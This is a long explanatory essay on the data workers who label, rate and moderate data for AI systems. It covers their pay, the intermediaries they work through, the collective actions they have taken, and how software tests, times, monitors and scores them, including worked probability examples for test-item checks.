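# Why the workers who train AI are more exposed to harm from algorithms, and how that grievance leads to collective action

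## Who trains AI systems and what the argument says

Data workers are paid to label, rate, write or moderate the data that AI systems learn from or rely on. Few work directly for the companies that build those systems. Most get tasks through websites or work for outsourcing firms, and software often assigns their work, scores it and sometimes ends it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, argued that these workers are more likely than engineers to be harmed by the algorithm itself, and more likely to make that harm their grievance when they act collectively.

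Joan Kinyua, who has a business degree, used to annotate street images for self-driving cars. She took up labelling because advertisements presented it as a way for women to enter the tech industry. Julia Kloiber and Zara Rahman tell her story in *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), an article for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. A job like hers starts with a client, the technology company that buys the data work. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, needs someone to mark the pedestrians and vehicles in its camera footage so that a model can learn to find them in unmarked footage. The client usually passes the images to an intermediary, which splits the order into small pieces. A worker opens an image, draws a box or polygon around each object, picks a label and sends the image back. The intermediary checks the results and delivers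 them to the client as a dataset.

Kinyua worked at home, for up to 20 hours a day at the busiest times, and paid for her own computer and broadband. Her tasks were so small that she often didn't know which company or product they were for. After a couple of years, the company that assigned the tasks deleted her profile overnight, and she lost her income.

Clients also leave the management of workers to intermediaries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers gather human judgements, quotes Anthropic's statement that the platforms it uses "are responsible for engaging and managing data workers". In Africa, there can be several intermediaries between client and worker. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, reports that participants in a consultation there said workers struggled to find out who was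 responsible for their wages or complaints.

### The work and the intermediaries

Labelling also includes tagging the sentiment or intent of a text, transcribing speech, and marking anomalies in sensor readings, such as a spike in heart rate. Moderators decide whether posts may stay on a social network, and Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that companies train automatic detection systems on datasets of these decisions.

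Chatbots created a large demand for people to rate their answers. A rater compares two answers from a model and picks the better one, judging accuracy, tone and possible harm. Developers then train the model to produce the kind of answer raters prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other workers write example questions and answers for a model to imitate, or try to provoke it into unsafe replies. Some do the machine's work themselves. Kloiber and Rahman mention grocery-store robots in Japan that people in the Philippines steer remotely.

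Task platforms and outsourcing firms organise most of this work. A task platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen or Clickworker, is a website that hands out pieces of work to people it treats as independent contractors. An outsourcing firm, such as Sama or Teleperformance, employs data workers, often in an office, to serve a technology company. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes platforms as the more common route into data work, with some workers coming in through companies and call centres.

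Platform workers have no employment contract, so minimum wages and social insurance generally do not cover them. They are paid by the task and earn nothing for the time in between. Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, asked governments to count training, waiting and preparation as paid time. Outsourcing firms do offer a contract and a workplace, but little job security. According to GIZ, most of their workers are on short-term contracts, and in Kenya employers have set contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular benefits.

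A worker's country can affect pay more than the type of intermediary does. GIZ cites press reports that contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned under $2 for similar tasks. At the top of the market, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates of $24 to $300 an hour on 4 December 2026 for legal, medical and financial experts living in the United States. These are advertised rates, and yearly income may still be low if the tasks run out. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people in this tier as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Julián Posada, who studied Venezuelan data workers, argues that gig-style conditions now reach doctors and lawyers, according to Hendrix's summary in *Julián Posada on the People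 Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026).

Platforms and outsourcing firms also manage people differently, but the sources disagree on how. According to Pidoux and colleagues, outsourcing firms use human managers, while platforms use algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors, scores, pays or dismisses workers. The offices in the GIZ study have team leaders and quality auditors, but they also have software that times each item and flags inactivity. The difference is probably one of degree, since a moderator in an office has a human manager who often relies on numbers from software.

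### How many data workers there are

Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. The World Bank's estimate of 150 to 430 million measures something else, but campaigners often cite it as the number of data workers, and EDRi repeats it in its article about Kinyua.

The range comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, a study of online gig work led by Datta and Chen (2023). The study sorts this work into eight kinds, including microtasks such as image tagging, but also software development, logo design, translation, bookkeeping and legal consulting. It covers people who find work through platforms without being their employees, so it counts a freelance web designer in Manila but not a moderator on the payroll of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. The range is therefore far too broad as an estimate of the number of data workers, and it still misses many of them. The sociologist Antonio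 Casilli noted the breadth of the category soon after publication, in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023).

Even for gig work in general, the two ends of the range measure different things. For the lower figure, the World Bank team collected or predicted the number of registered workers on each platform and divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms per worker. That gave 154 million people, of whom the team thought about 52 million were active. For the upper figure, it ran an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, asking whether people had done any short online task through a website or app in the past 12 months. Of 7,015 respondents, 956 had. Scaling this up and adding North America from older studies gave 435 million. About a quarter of these people work less than ten hours a week online and get less than a quarter of their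 income that way. When the team checked its method against labour force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, the survey figure that included such occasional workers was more than four times too high.

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that data work in the United States provided about 200,000 people with "earning opportunities" in 2024, plus 9,000 full-time jobs. The first number is a headcount, so someone who labels data for one weekend may count the same as someone who does it all year. The economists based it on the records of a single company, Scale AI, which sells data work, and on their own estimate of the market's size. Salim Wagner and colleagues write only of "millions" of data workers worldwide, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

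### Trainers, designers and harm

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define an AI trainer as someone who feeds data into an existing AI technology, supplements AI systems with human labour, or does work that AI systems control. This category is wider than data workers. It includes ride-hailing drivers and people who shop for others through an app, even if they never label an image, because an app directs them and their trips and purchases supply it with data. Ordinary users of a search engine also supply data, but they get only the product in return, and the definition excludes them. An AI designer is a worker who designs, builds or applies an AI system or the infrastructure around it, such as a researcher or programmer.

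Nedzhvetskaya and Tan accept the criticism that this division is too neat, since a system depends on its trainers' labour as much as on its designers' code. They keep it because employers treat the two groups so differently, often along lines of class, race, gender and nationality. However, "trainer" is such a broad term that a strike by delivery riders can be good evidence about trainers but rather weak evidence about people who label images at home. Some people now do both kinds of work. According to GIZ, Uber has begun to offer drivers in the United States and 12 Indian cities small data tasks through its driver app.

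Their chapter also defines harm narrowly, as damage that a system does even when it works as intended, which excludes faults and negligence. Their clearest case is food delivery in China. The two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, built dispatch systems to shorten delivery times, and the companies say the systems did so. Riders showed that the apps reached those times partly by sending them down one-way streets against the traffic. This counts as harm because the apps had not malfunctioned. An app crash that lost a rider a day's pay would not count, because it would be a fault.

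Data workers may be unable to tell a harm from a fault. The closure of Kinyua's account was a harm in this sense if a rule worked as its makers intended, and a fault if a bug caused it. Kloiber and Rahman do not say whether software was involved at all, and GIZ found that workers rarely see the reasoning behind their scores.

Data work can harm people in several ways. Harm from control is the loss of pay, work or health that algorithmic management causes. Harm from material is psychological injury from content that someone must view or write to train or run a system. Harm from replacement is the loss of work to a system that the worker helped to train. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write of harm "from the algorithm itself", which best describes harm from control. It describes harm from material less well, because a violent image injures the person who labels it whether software or a supervisor assigned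 it.

### Four premises

The claim takes up one sentence of the chapter. Four premises, any of which could be false, are needed to get from that claim to the idea that harm leads to collective action (joint action by two or more people to bring about or resist a change, such as a strike, an open letter or a group lawsuit).

The first premise is that trainers work under AI systems or inside them. Much of this is true by definition. A driver counts as a trainer partly because an AI system controls their work, and anyone who labels data for a system is inside it in some sense. The claim that software also manages data workers needs evidence. The premise would fail for them if human supervisors made most of the decisions about tasks, pay and dismissal and the software only kept records. That is a real possibility in the outsourcing firms, given what Pidoux and colleagues write about human management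 there.

The next claim is that the systems harm trainers more than they harm designers. Establishing this requires evidence about programmers as well as data workers, since employers can also monitor programmers or replace them with software. It also requires evidence that the systems cause the harm. If labellers with the same wages and insecure contracts fared just as badly under a human boss, the contracts would explain the harm better than the algorithm would.

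The third premise is that when trainers organise, they rely more than designers do on subjection claims, in which workers argue that the system harms them. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who studied 25 collective actions reported in the press between 2010 and 2020, distinguish two other grounds on which workers demand a say. In product claims, workers object to the use of a system they made, and in knowledge claims, they cite their close working knowledge of it. Trainers sometimes argue on these other grounds, and the premise would be false if they mostly did. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe a complaint about the product in which trainers objected, on an internal message board, to tagging photos of home interiors where people were naked or changing clothes, because those people might not know that anyone was watching. The African moderators who worked with Pidoux and colleagues want recognition of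 their skills along with better conditions, a demand that does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

The last premise is that the harm helps to cause the action. This goes further than the chapter, which says that trainers use harm as a claim. Workers can cite harm in a protest without it being their reason for protesting, and the chapter attributes collective action to the absence or failure of other ways of exerting influence. If the premise is true, workers whom a system harms more should be more likely to act than similar workers whom it harms less. It would be false if harm made no difference after accounting for who could talk to colleagues, who had help from a union and who had already lost the job. There is already some reason to doubt it, because software controls platform workers most tightly, yet GIZ sees a better foundation for organising in the offices of specialised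 outsourcing firms. People there sit in the same room, while platform workers are scattered and mostly strangers to each other.

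## What recorded collective actions show about trainers' claims

The 25 collective actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied seem to give only limited support to their argument about workers' grievances. Workers made a subjection claim in all ten actions that included trainers and in only one of the other 15, but part of this contrast follows from how Nedzhvetskaya and Tan defined trainers and chose the actions. The data workers among the trainers also seem to have protested more about pay and working conditions than about algorithms.

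### From a reported harm to a protest

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide a workplace's handling of a harm into three steps: identification, the governance decision and the response. The person who identifies the harm may be an employee who notices it during ordinary work, or an AI ethicist, whose job is to study AI systems for possible harm. They may anticipate the harm, as Microsoft employees did when they asked the company not to bid for a military contract, or report it years after it began.

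Managers then make the governance decision by checking whether an existing policy covers the harm, sometimes with advice from ethicists, and choosing how to respond. This decision can lead to disputes because admitting a harm may mean giving up a profitable product or customer. Ten of the 25 actions were protests against particular corporate contracts.

If everyone agrees on the response, labellers may have to relabel some data, or engineers may have to change the product. If not, workers can drop the matter, blow the whistle alone or act together. Collective action is therefore part of the response, but workers can use it to challenge any earlier decision, including a refusal to accept that there is a harm.

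In 2018, about 5,000 Google employees joined a campaign to make the company end its contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used machine learning to improve the targeting of drone strikes. That June, after several months of protest, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to build AI likely to cause overall harm. The principles gave employees a written policy to appeal to, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that principles alone do not make a company's internal oversight more objective.

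The model suits an office better than a task platform, where workers may have nobody to report a harm to. Posada's study of Venezuelan data workers, *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, describes Roberto, a Black worker whose identity the platform's facial recognition system could not verify. When he asked for help on the platform's chat server, a moderator expelled him from the server. Trainers in that position may turn to collective action because they have no complaints channel, whether or not they suffer more harm than engineers do.

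### Three grounds for a demand

Instacart shoppers, who buy groceries for customers through an app, made a subjection claim when they walked out in November 2019. Among other things, they accused the company of using algorithms to reduce their own pay.

The Microsoft employees made a product claim when they protested against JEDI, a cloud computing contract meant to speed up the US military's adoption of AI. In their open letter of October 2018, they urged tech employees everywhere to "ask how your work will be used", but they did not say that the contract would hurt them.

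The chapter's main example of a knowledge claim is a 1986 letter to President Reagan about the missile defence project known as Star Wars. It came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that included 14 AT&T employees. The signatories said the project's software would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They argued from experience that all large programs contain bugs and that nobody could fully test one of that size.

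Workers can make several claims at once. In 2014, for example, Mechanical Turk workers and academics used a site called Dynamo to write guidelines for researchers who post tasks on the platform. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recorded all three claims for that action.

### How the archive was built

The 25 actions come from a larger archive that Tan and Nedzhvetskaya published as *Collective Action in Tech* (2020). They searched a news database for articles on the computing industry in which a term such as "strike", "petition" or "open letter" appeared within 25 words of a term such as "employee" or "contract". They found other cases through organisers, labour reporters, Google Alerts and public submissions.

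Nedzhvetskaya and Tan started with more than 300 collective actions from 2010 to 2020 and selected the 25 that directly mentioned or involved AI. An action counted if at least two current or recent tech workers took up a shared cause of wider public interest and presented it to people outside their own group. Lawsuits counted only if they had class action status or set off further action, and actions begun by management did not count.

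The archive's compilers searched only in English, and they acknowledge that this skews it heavily towards actions reported in the English-language press. They also believe that news outlets' location and politics affect which protests get reported. Of the recorded actions up to 2020, 72% took place in the United States, in Canada or online, and 58% at seven American companies. The compilers invited contributions from the public to correct the skew, but these made up only about 5% of the entries. None of the 25 descriptions mentions data workers in Africa or Latin America.

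The archive also seems to have stopped growing. Its old GitHub page lists 506 actions, the newest from April 2022, and has a notice that the database has moved. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, gives the same total and lists the project as "put to rest". The group behind the archive, Collective Action in Tech, now describes itself as a community of workers who share stories and resources. For the years since 2020, the argument has to be checked against individual cases.

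### Counting the 25 actions

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list the claims and the type of worker for each action but do not add them up, so the totals below are a new count of their table. An action with several claims appears in several columns.

| Who took part | Actions | Subjection | Product | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers, with or without designers | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| – data workers | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
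| – drivers, couriers and shoppers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Designers and ethicists only | 15 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

The two groups overlap. Designers also took part in five of the ten trainer actions, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan label three of the other 15 actions "mostly designers". The overlap matters most for product claims, because both trainer actions that included one were joint projects with academics on Mechanical Turk. The archive therefore has no case of trainers making a product claim on their own.

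Designers claimed to be subject to harm themselves in only one recorded action, at Microsoft in June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. About 250 employees signed an email asking the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle Police Department, and wrote that they had witnessed or suffered police violence against peaceful protesters. Microsoft did not cancel the contract, but the following month it banned the use of its facial recognition software.

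In the same month, 1,650 Google employees asked their company to stop selling technology to the police, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan classed that letter as a product claim. The demands at the two companies were nearly the same, and only the reasons differed. The classification therefore depends on judging workers' main reasons, but the chapter gives no detailed rules for doing so and mentions no check by a second reader. The Microsoft case also fits the idea of subjection only loosely, because the signatories said that the police had hurt them but did not say that a Microsoft system had.

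### Why the contrast is weaker than it looks

Some of the result is true by definition. People who count as trainers because AI systems control their work are likely to complain about that control when they protest about their jobs. The selection of cases adds to the problem, because an action could be included if workers were protesting against the use of AI to control their own labour, which is already a subjection claim.

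Pay complaints also get into the sample more easily when they come from trainers. The sample includes a 2014 campaign in which Mechanical Turk workers emailed Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about low pay and a lack of representation. An engineer's pay dispute would rarely mention AI, so it would normally be left out. The wider archive has plenty of these disputes, such as a February 2022 letter from Google employees in North Carolina against lower regional salaries. If they counted, designers would appear to complain about their own treatment much more often. The Google letter had nothing to do with harm from an AI system, but the description of the Bezos campaign doesn't mention any such harm either.

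The number of rows is a poor measure of how much protest there was. A single row covers at least 45 strikes by Chinese food couriers in 2019, while two letters about the departure of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru from Google take up two rows. If each strike had its own row, there would be at least 54 trainer actions, most of them by couriers.

The recount for data workers most weakens the claim about algorithms. Four of their seven actions took place on Mechanical Turk and three at Facebook, and designers took part in all but two. All seven include a subjection claim, but an algorithm is not the stated cause of the harm in any of the descriptions. On Mechanical Turk, workers complained to Bezos about pay, reviewed the people who post tasks, wrote guidelines for researchers and helped build a better-paying alternative platform. At Facebook, the disputes were over moderators' working conditions,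 their second-class status and their return to the office during the pandemic. Three later entries about Facebook moderators, from October 2021 to January 2022, concern low wages, missing pay and another order to return to the office.

Software is much more prominent in the other three trainer actions. Instacart shoppers blamed algorithms for lower pay, British Uber drivers sued over algorithms that dismissed them, and some of the Chinese couriers objected to a new way of calculating distances. Harm "from the algorithm itself" therefore describes well what app-based drivers and couriers protested about, but the archive contains little evidence that it applies to people who label data or moderate posts. However, the archive's descriptions are only a sentence or two long and may leave out complaints that workers made about software.

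### Objections that never become news

The archive covers only workers who acted and whose action its makers heard about, mostly through the press. It misses cases like that of the trainers who objected to tagging photos of people undressed at home. Posada, who first reported the case, quotes their exchange on the platform's forum, where one worker joked that if robots ever came to dominate the world, "that's on us". A moderator then told the workers not to make the matter public.

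This was a product objection by trainers, but it is not among Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's 25 actions. Leaving it out is consistent with their rules, since the workers were talking among themselves and made no demand. The moderator's warning may be part of why they went no further. Roberto had doubts about the same photos but never raised them, because workers could be expelled "for anything". Posada also quotes a platform's guidance for people working on a large tech company's tasks, which began its answer to a question about requests for something illegal with "Drop your morals at the door."

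Engineers also take risks when they speak out. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticised the company, including its sale of AI to oil companies. But engineers at Google or Microsoft know what they are building, and newspapers are interested in their letters. Many data workers don't know what their labels are for, which makes it hard to object to the product. The archive therefore probably understates how often trainers have moral objections to their work, though it doesn't show by how much.

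A wider search does find more protest. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* draws on forums, Facebook groups and Reddit threads as well as newspapers and scientific papers, and it includes 30 cases from workplaces under algorithmic management alone. These are sorted by the method workers used, not by their claims, so the collection does not show whether product claims are more common outside press coverage.

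### Designers' letters since 2020

Several of the best-known letters from designers since 2020 follow the old pattern. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes how Google and Amazon workers wrote anonymously to press their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. The workers feared that the technology would be used against Palestinians.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, they urged their companies to keep refusing permission to use "our models" for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. This product claim is much like those over Maven and JEDI, except that employees of rival companies made it together.

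"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026, is harder to classify. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The full text, with 1,224 signatures, appears in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

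Some signatories added comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied from the statement's website. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, made a knowledge claim when he wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month and that progress had sped up as a result. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a dangerous race, which is closer to a product claim. Jon Wolverton, also of Google, wrote that AI could do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else. Wolverton shares this danger with everybody, and it does not come from being managed by software, so his comment is not a claim of subjection, although it sounds like one.

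The statement is a poor test of Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's model in any case, because the model explains how workers come to challenge a decision by management. This statement made a request to the government, and management supported it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

Designers also organise over their own jobs. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 labour organisers in the United States, most of them full-time employees of technology companies, and found layoffs and pay among their reasons for unionising. Protests over jobs and protests over products may be connected. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025), a study of tech workers, found that social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. It suggests that campaigning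 over social issues builds solidarity among employees and brings them into conflict with management. An engineer who first protests about a product may therefore later make demands about working conditions.

Meta is the clearest recent exception to the pattern. In April 2026, the company announced that it would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasional images of their screens, to train AI agents to use computers. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, about a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" and employees would direct and review them.

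Meta employees demanded in a petition that the company stop collecting their data to train machine-learning models (*Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, reposted by reasonableklout). They also complained about missing privacy reviews. In May, flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). With job cuts so close, some employees may have feared replacement as well as surveillance.

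By early June, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, it paused the whole programme, but only after sensitive data had become visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). The protest probably led Meta to allow breaks and exemptions, but it is less clear that it also led Meta to pause the programme.

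A programmer who objects to being recorded is a designer making a subjection claim, and the archive shows only one such claim by a designer before 2021. But under Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition, the programmer became a trainer as soon as the recordings went into a model. A definition this flexible can turn almost any counterexample into a confirmation. The case does support their broader idea that workers' claims depend on their position in relation to the system. Once a technology company started using its highly paid staff as a source of data, they made much the same kind of complaint as Instacart shoppers.

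## How software scores, pays and removes data workers

Data workers rarely blamed an algorithm in the protests that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recorded, yet software is involved in most decisions about their work. It can mark an entry test, hand out tasks, time them, check the answers and close an account. A careful worker can lose pay or access at any of these steps, often without any malfunction. People also make many of these decisions, and some losses come from the contract terms rather than the software.

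Much of the evidence from the United States comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in, so the percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. Respondents named 28 intermediaries, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and about four in five were employees rather than contractors.

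### Entry tests

New workers usually have to prove who they are and pass a test before they get any paid work. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study based on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations, lists phone numbers, addresses and ID numbers among the things companies ask for. Workers then complete assessments or sample tasks, and those who do well enough get access to a project.

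A capable person can fail a test because the instructions are unclear. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* mentions long tests with conflicting instructions, which left labellers unsure whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counted as a shirt. One American who had worked for several platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier, told the survey team that people could also pass an unpaid test and then get no tasks.

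In the survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests, and 26% said they were not paid for training, rising to 56% among contractors. Only 15% called the training highly effective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Workers who have never learned a client's rules will do badly on any check that assumes they know them.

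Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms on their working conditions, reports that Appen has cut the number of unpaid assessments it requires.

### Waiting for tasks

Some platforms let workers pick tasks from a list, some give each worker a queue, and some assign people to projects. Software can decide who is eligible based on past scores, tests passed and location. Workers see the tasks on offer but may not know why there are so few.

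Privacy International reports that tasks on Appen's platform appear in the queue without any clear system, so workers have to keep watching the screen. An annotator in Kenya got into the habit of waking every few hours at night to check for tasks on Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, told the American survey team that workers on the platform left their computers on and sometimes started at 3 a.m., when well-paid tasks appeared.

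Two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% earned anything for that time. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Someone on that pay who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn $11.76 an hour. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated such a figure, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at least some of the time.

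Software may decide how long workers wait for tasks, but their contract determines whether they are paid for that time. Unpaid waiting also happens in offices, where humans have more say in who gets work. Fairwork (2025) assessed Appen's office in Cavite, in the Philippines, surveying 129 of about 1,400 data workers and interviewing 14. When a client had less work, Appen put some of the team on unpaid "mandatory time off". Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week and gave workers flexibility when demand varied. One annotator, whom Fairwork calls Marites, said she had at times gone months without pay.

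Pay for a task may also change. Privacy International cites former Scale AI employees who said Remotasks set pay by something like surge pricing, which took into account how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. Workers had suspected this but couldn't see the calculation. GIZ, however, considers it uncertain whether companies use offers and bonuses to steer data workers as ride-hailing apps do with drivers.

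According to Fairwork, Remotasks has since started paying workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before they label it. It also now limits how many tasks one person can claim, so that others get a chance, and explains more about how it allocates work, including its use of automated systems. Fairwork still gave it only 2 points out of 10.

### Task times

Many employers set an average estimated time, or AET, for each type of task. A contractor on Google projects called the AET "the almighty driver". In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an AET, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

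The AET can also limit pay. A Telus worker gave the example of checking a YouTube video against the rules. The video might be three hours long, but the time allowed was five minutes. A worker who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. Someone who watches more of the video will probably make a better decision but earn less per hour.

Outlier had a harsher rule on certain projects. If a worker went over the maximum time, the task expired and the worker earned nothing for it. A former worker described tasks in which people had two hours to provoke a model into a bad answer. They lost two hours' pay if the model kept behaving well, so a skilled worker was more likely to go unpaid when the model was better.

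Workers can sometimes avoid the problem by skipping or escalating a task, and more than 60% of respondents did so at least occasionally because the AET was too short. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the client set the time limit, assured workers that returning a task would not affect their rating. However, if the time ran out before a worker submitted an answer or returned the task, it counted towards a separate abandonment rate. Moderators may have less choice. One of GIZ's interviewees said that moderators couldn't skip any items in their queue, and another mentioned a limit of 50 seconds per task.

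### Monitoring

While people work, software can record their mouse movements, keystrokes, browsing and breaks. Some companies use live video to check that the person at the computer is the account holder, and they may penalise anyone who covers the camera. One worker told GIZ that their company had watched them for two years while they worked from home.

At its office, Appen turned such records into a target. On some projects, workers had to log eight hours of "tool time", the time they spent submitting tasks. After two minutes of inactivity, the software counted idle time instead. Everyone was supposed to have 30 minutes of paid breaks a day, but on certain projects workers got them only if they logged the full eight hours of tool time. Workers told Fairwork they were afraid to take their breaks or leave their desks. Marites said colleagues would click her mouse for her while she went to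 the toilet.

Tool time is a poor measure of the quality of someone's work. A worker who stops to think about a difficult image could look less busy than one who clicks through a batch without thinking. Another annotator, Carlos, said that he and his colleagues had to work overtime if they missed the target because of a power cut or a failed internet connection.

These workers may not be better off without the software. Managers at the same office walked the floor to see who was working, and Carlos said one of his colleagues got a warning for resting his eyes. But GIZ heard of a worker under strain who could talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. Human managers can be as harsh as an algorithm, but workers can at least explain a problem such as a power cut to them, which they can't do with a timer.

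Appen has since reduced its monitoring. In November 2024 it stopped recording workers' screens with a program called Time Doctor, except for people moderating explicit content from home, and in March 2025 it dropped the program altogether. Its privacy notice also rules out automated decisions about workers, including performance reviews. If Appen keeps to this, a person decides on every warning and dismissal at the office, but can still consult the software's figures. In Fairwork's survey, one in five workers struggled to meet their targets, and supervisors reprimanded them when they failed.

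### Test items

A test item is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to measure a worker's accuracy. Amazon Mechanical Turk's instructions for clients, *Assignment Review Policies*, describe how the platform used this method before it closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). The client supplied an answer key along with the tasks, and the software scored each worker as soon as they submitted their answers.

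Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes an example in which a worker screens a batch of 20 photos for inappropriate content. The client already knows the answers for five of them, but the worker can't tell which five. If the worker gets at least four of those five right, the client uses the worker's answers. If not, the software offers the batch to somebody else.

Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five photos would pass the test about 19% of the time. A longer test catches more careless workers, but it can still fail good ones, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

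Suppose that a worker is right 92% of the time and must get at least 18 of 20 test items right in each round. On average, this worker gets 18.4 right, so they are good enough for the job by the client's own standard. But the result varies from round to round:

| Test items right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18.9% |
| 19 | 32.8% |
| 18 | 27.1% |
| 17 or fewer (fail) | 21.2% |

The worker therefore fails about one round in five. Over five independent rounds, the chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.788⁵, or about 70%. If a single failure gets someone removed from a project, most workers this accurate will be gone after five rounds.

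If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and the software marks every answer to those items as wrong, the chance of getting credit for any one item falls to 0.92 × 0.95, or 87.4%. The worker then fails about 47% of rounds, despite being as accurate as before. The chance of at least one failure in five rounds rises to about 96%.

The same test also passes some weak workers. A worker who is right only 80% of the time passes about 21% of rounds. With 100 test items and the same 90% pass mark, that worker would pass fewer than 1% of rounds. The worker with 92% accuracy would still fail about 18% of the time, because their accuracy is so close to the pass mark. A client could fix this by lowering the pass mark or by looking at several rounds together. Adding test items costs money, because the client pays for answers it already has. In Amazon's example, the client already had answers for a quarter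 of the photos.

Real pass marks can be much stricter. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the survey team that employees had to reach 97% accuracy, using guidelines that didn't cover many of the AI answers they had to rate. In a set of 20 items, one mistake would put a worker below 97%. A participant in one of GIZ's consultations said workers there were not allowed even one mistake.

Answer keys are also quite likely to be wrong when the work is a matter of judgement. Somebody has to decide the right answer, and raters may reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. A former Outlier worker complained that the platform treated subjective projects as if they were objective.

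### Comparison with other workers

Most tasks have no answer key, so a client can give the same task to several people and accept the most common answer, a method known as consensus scoring. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies* describes a version of this method (a HIT, or human intelligence task, was Amazon's name for a task). The software looked for a majority answer and could automatically approve the workers who gave it. It treated differences in capitalisation or punctuation as mismatches, so a worker who typed "St Louis" would not have matched two others who typed "St. Louis".

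Clients could combine this with test items. In Amazon Mechanical Turk's second photo example, three people screen the same 20 photos, five of which have known answers. The software ignores anyone who gets fewer than four of those five right and compares the remaining workers' answers on the other 15 photos.

Consensus scoring works well against random mistakes and people who click without looking, because their answers are unlikely to match, but it works badly when many people make the same mistake. If three workers each have a 92% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a worker who gets it right will be outvoted less than 1% of the time. On a trick question that only 40% of workers get right, a correct worker will be outvoted 36% of the time. The method is therefore most likely to punish people who know the guidelines better than their colleagues do. Workers cannot see the other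 answers, so they may never learn that they were marked wrong because the others made the same mistake.

A reviewer's judgement can have the same effect. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had an answer marked down by someone without that expertise. The worker could appeal, but managers sometimes advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead. Only 14% of the survey's respondents thought their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear.

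### Rejection and the approval rate

On Mechanical Turk, clients had 30 days to approve or reject a submission, after which the software approved it automatically. Rejection left the worker unpaid for the task and lowered their approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that clients had accepted. Clients could use this rate to restrict who could take their tasks. After the platform closed, clients still had until 30 October 2026 to reject pending work.

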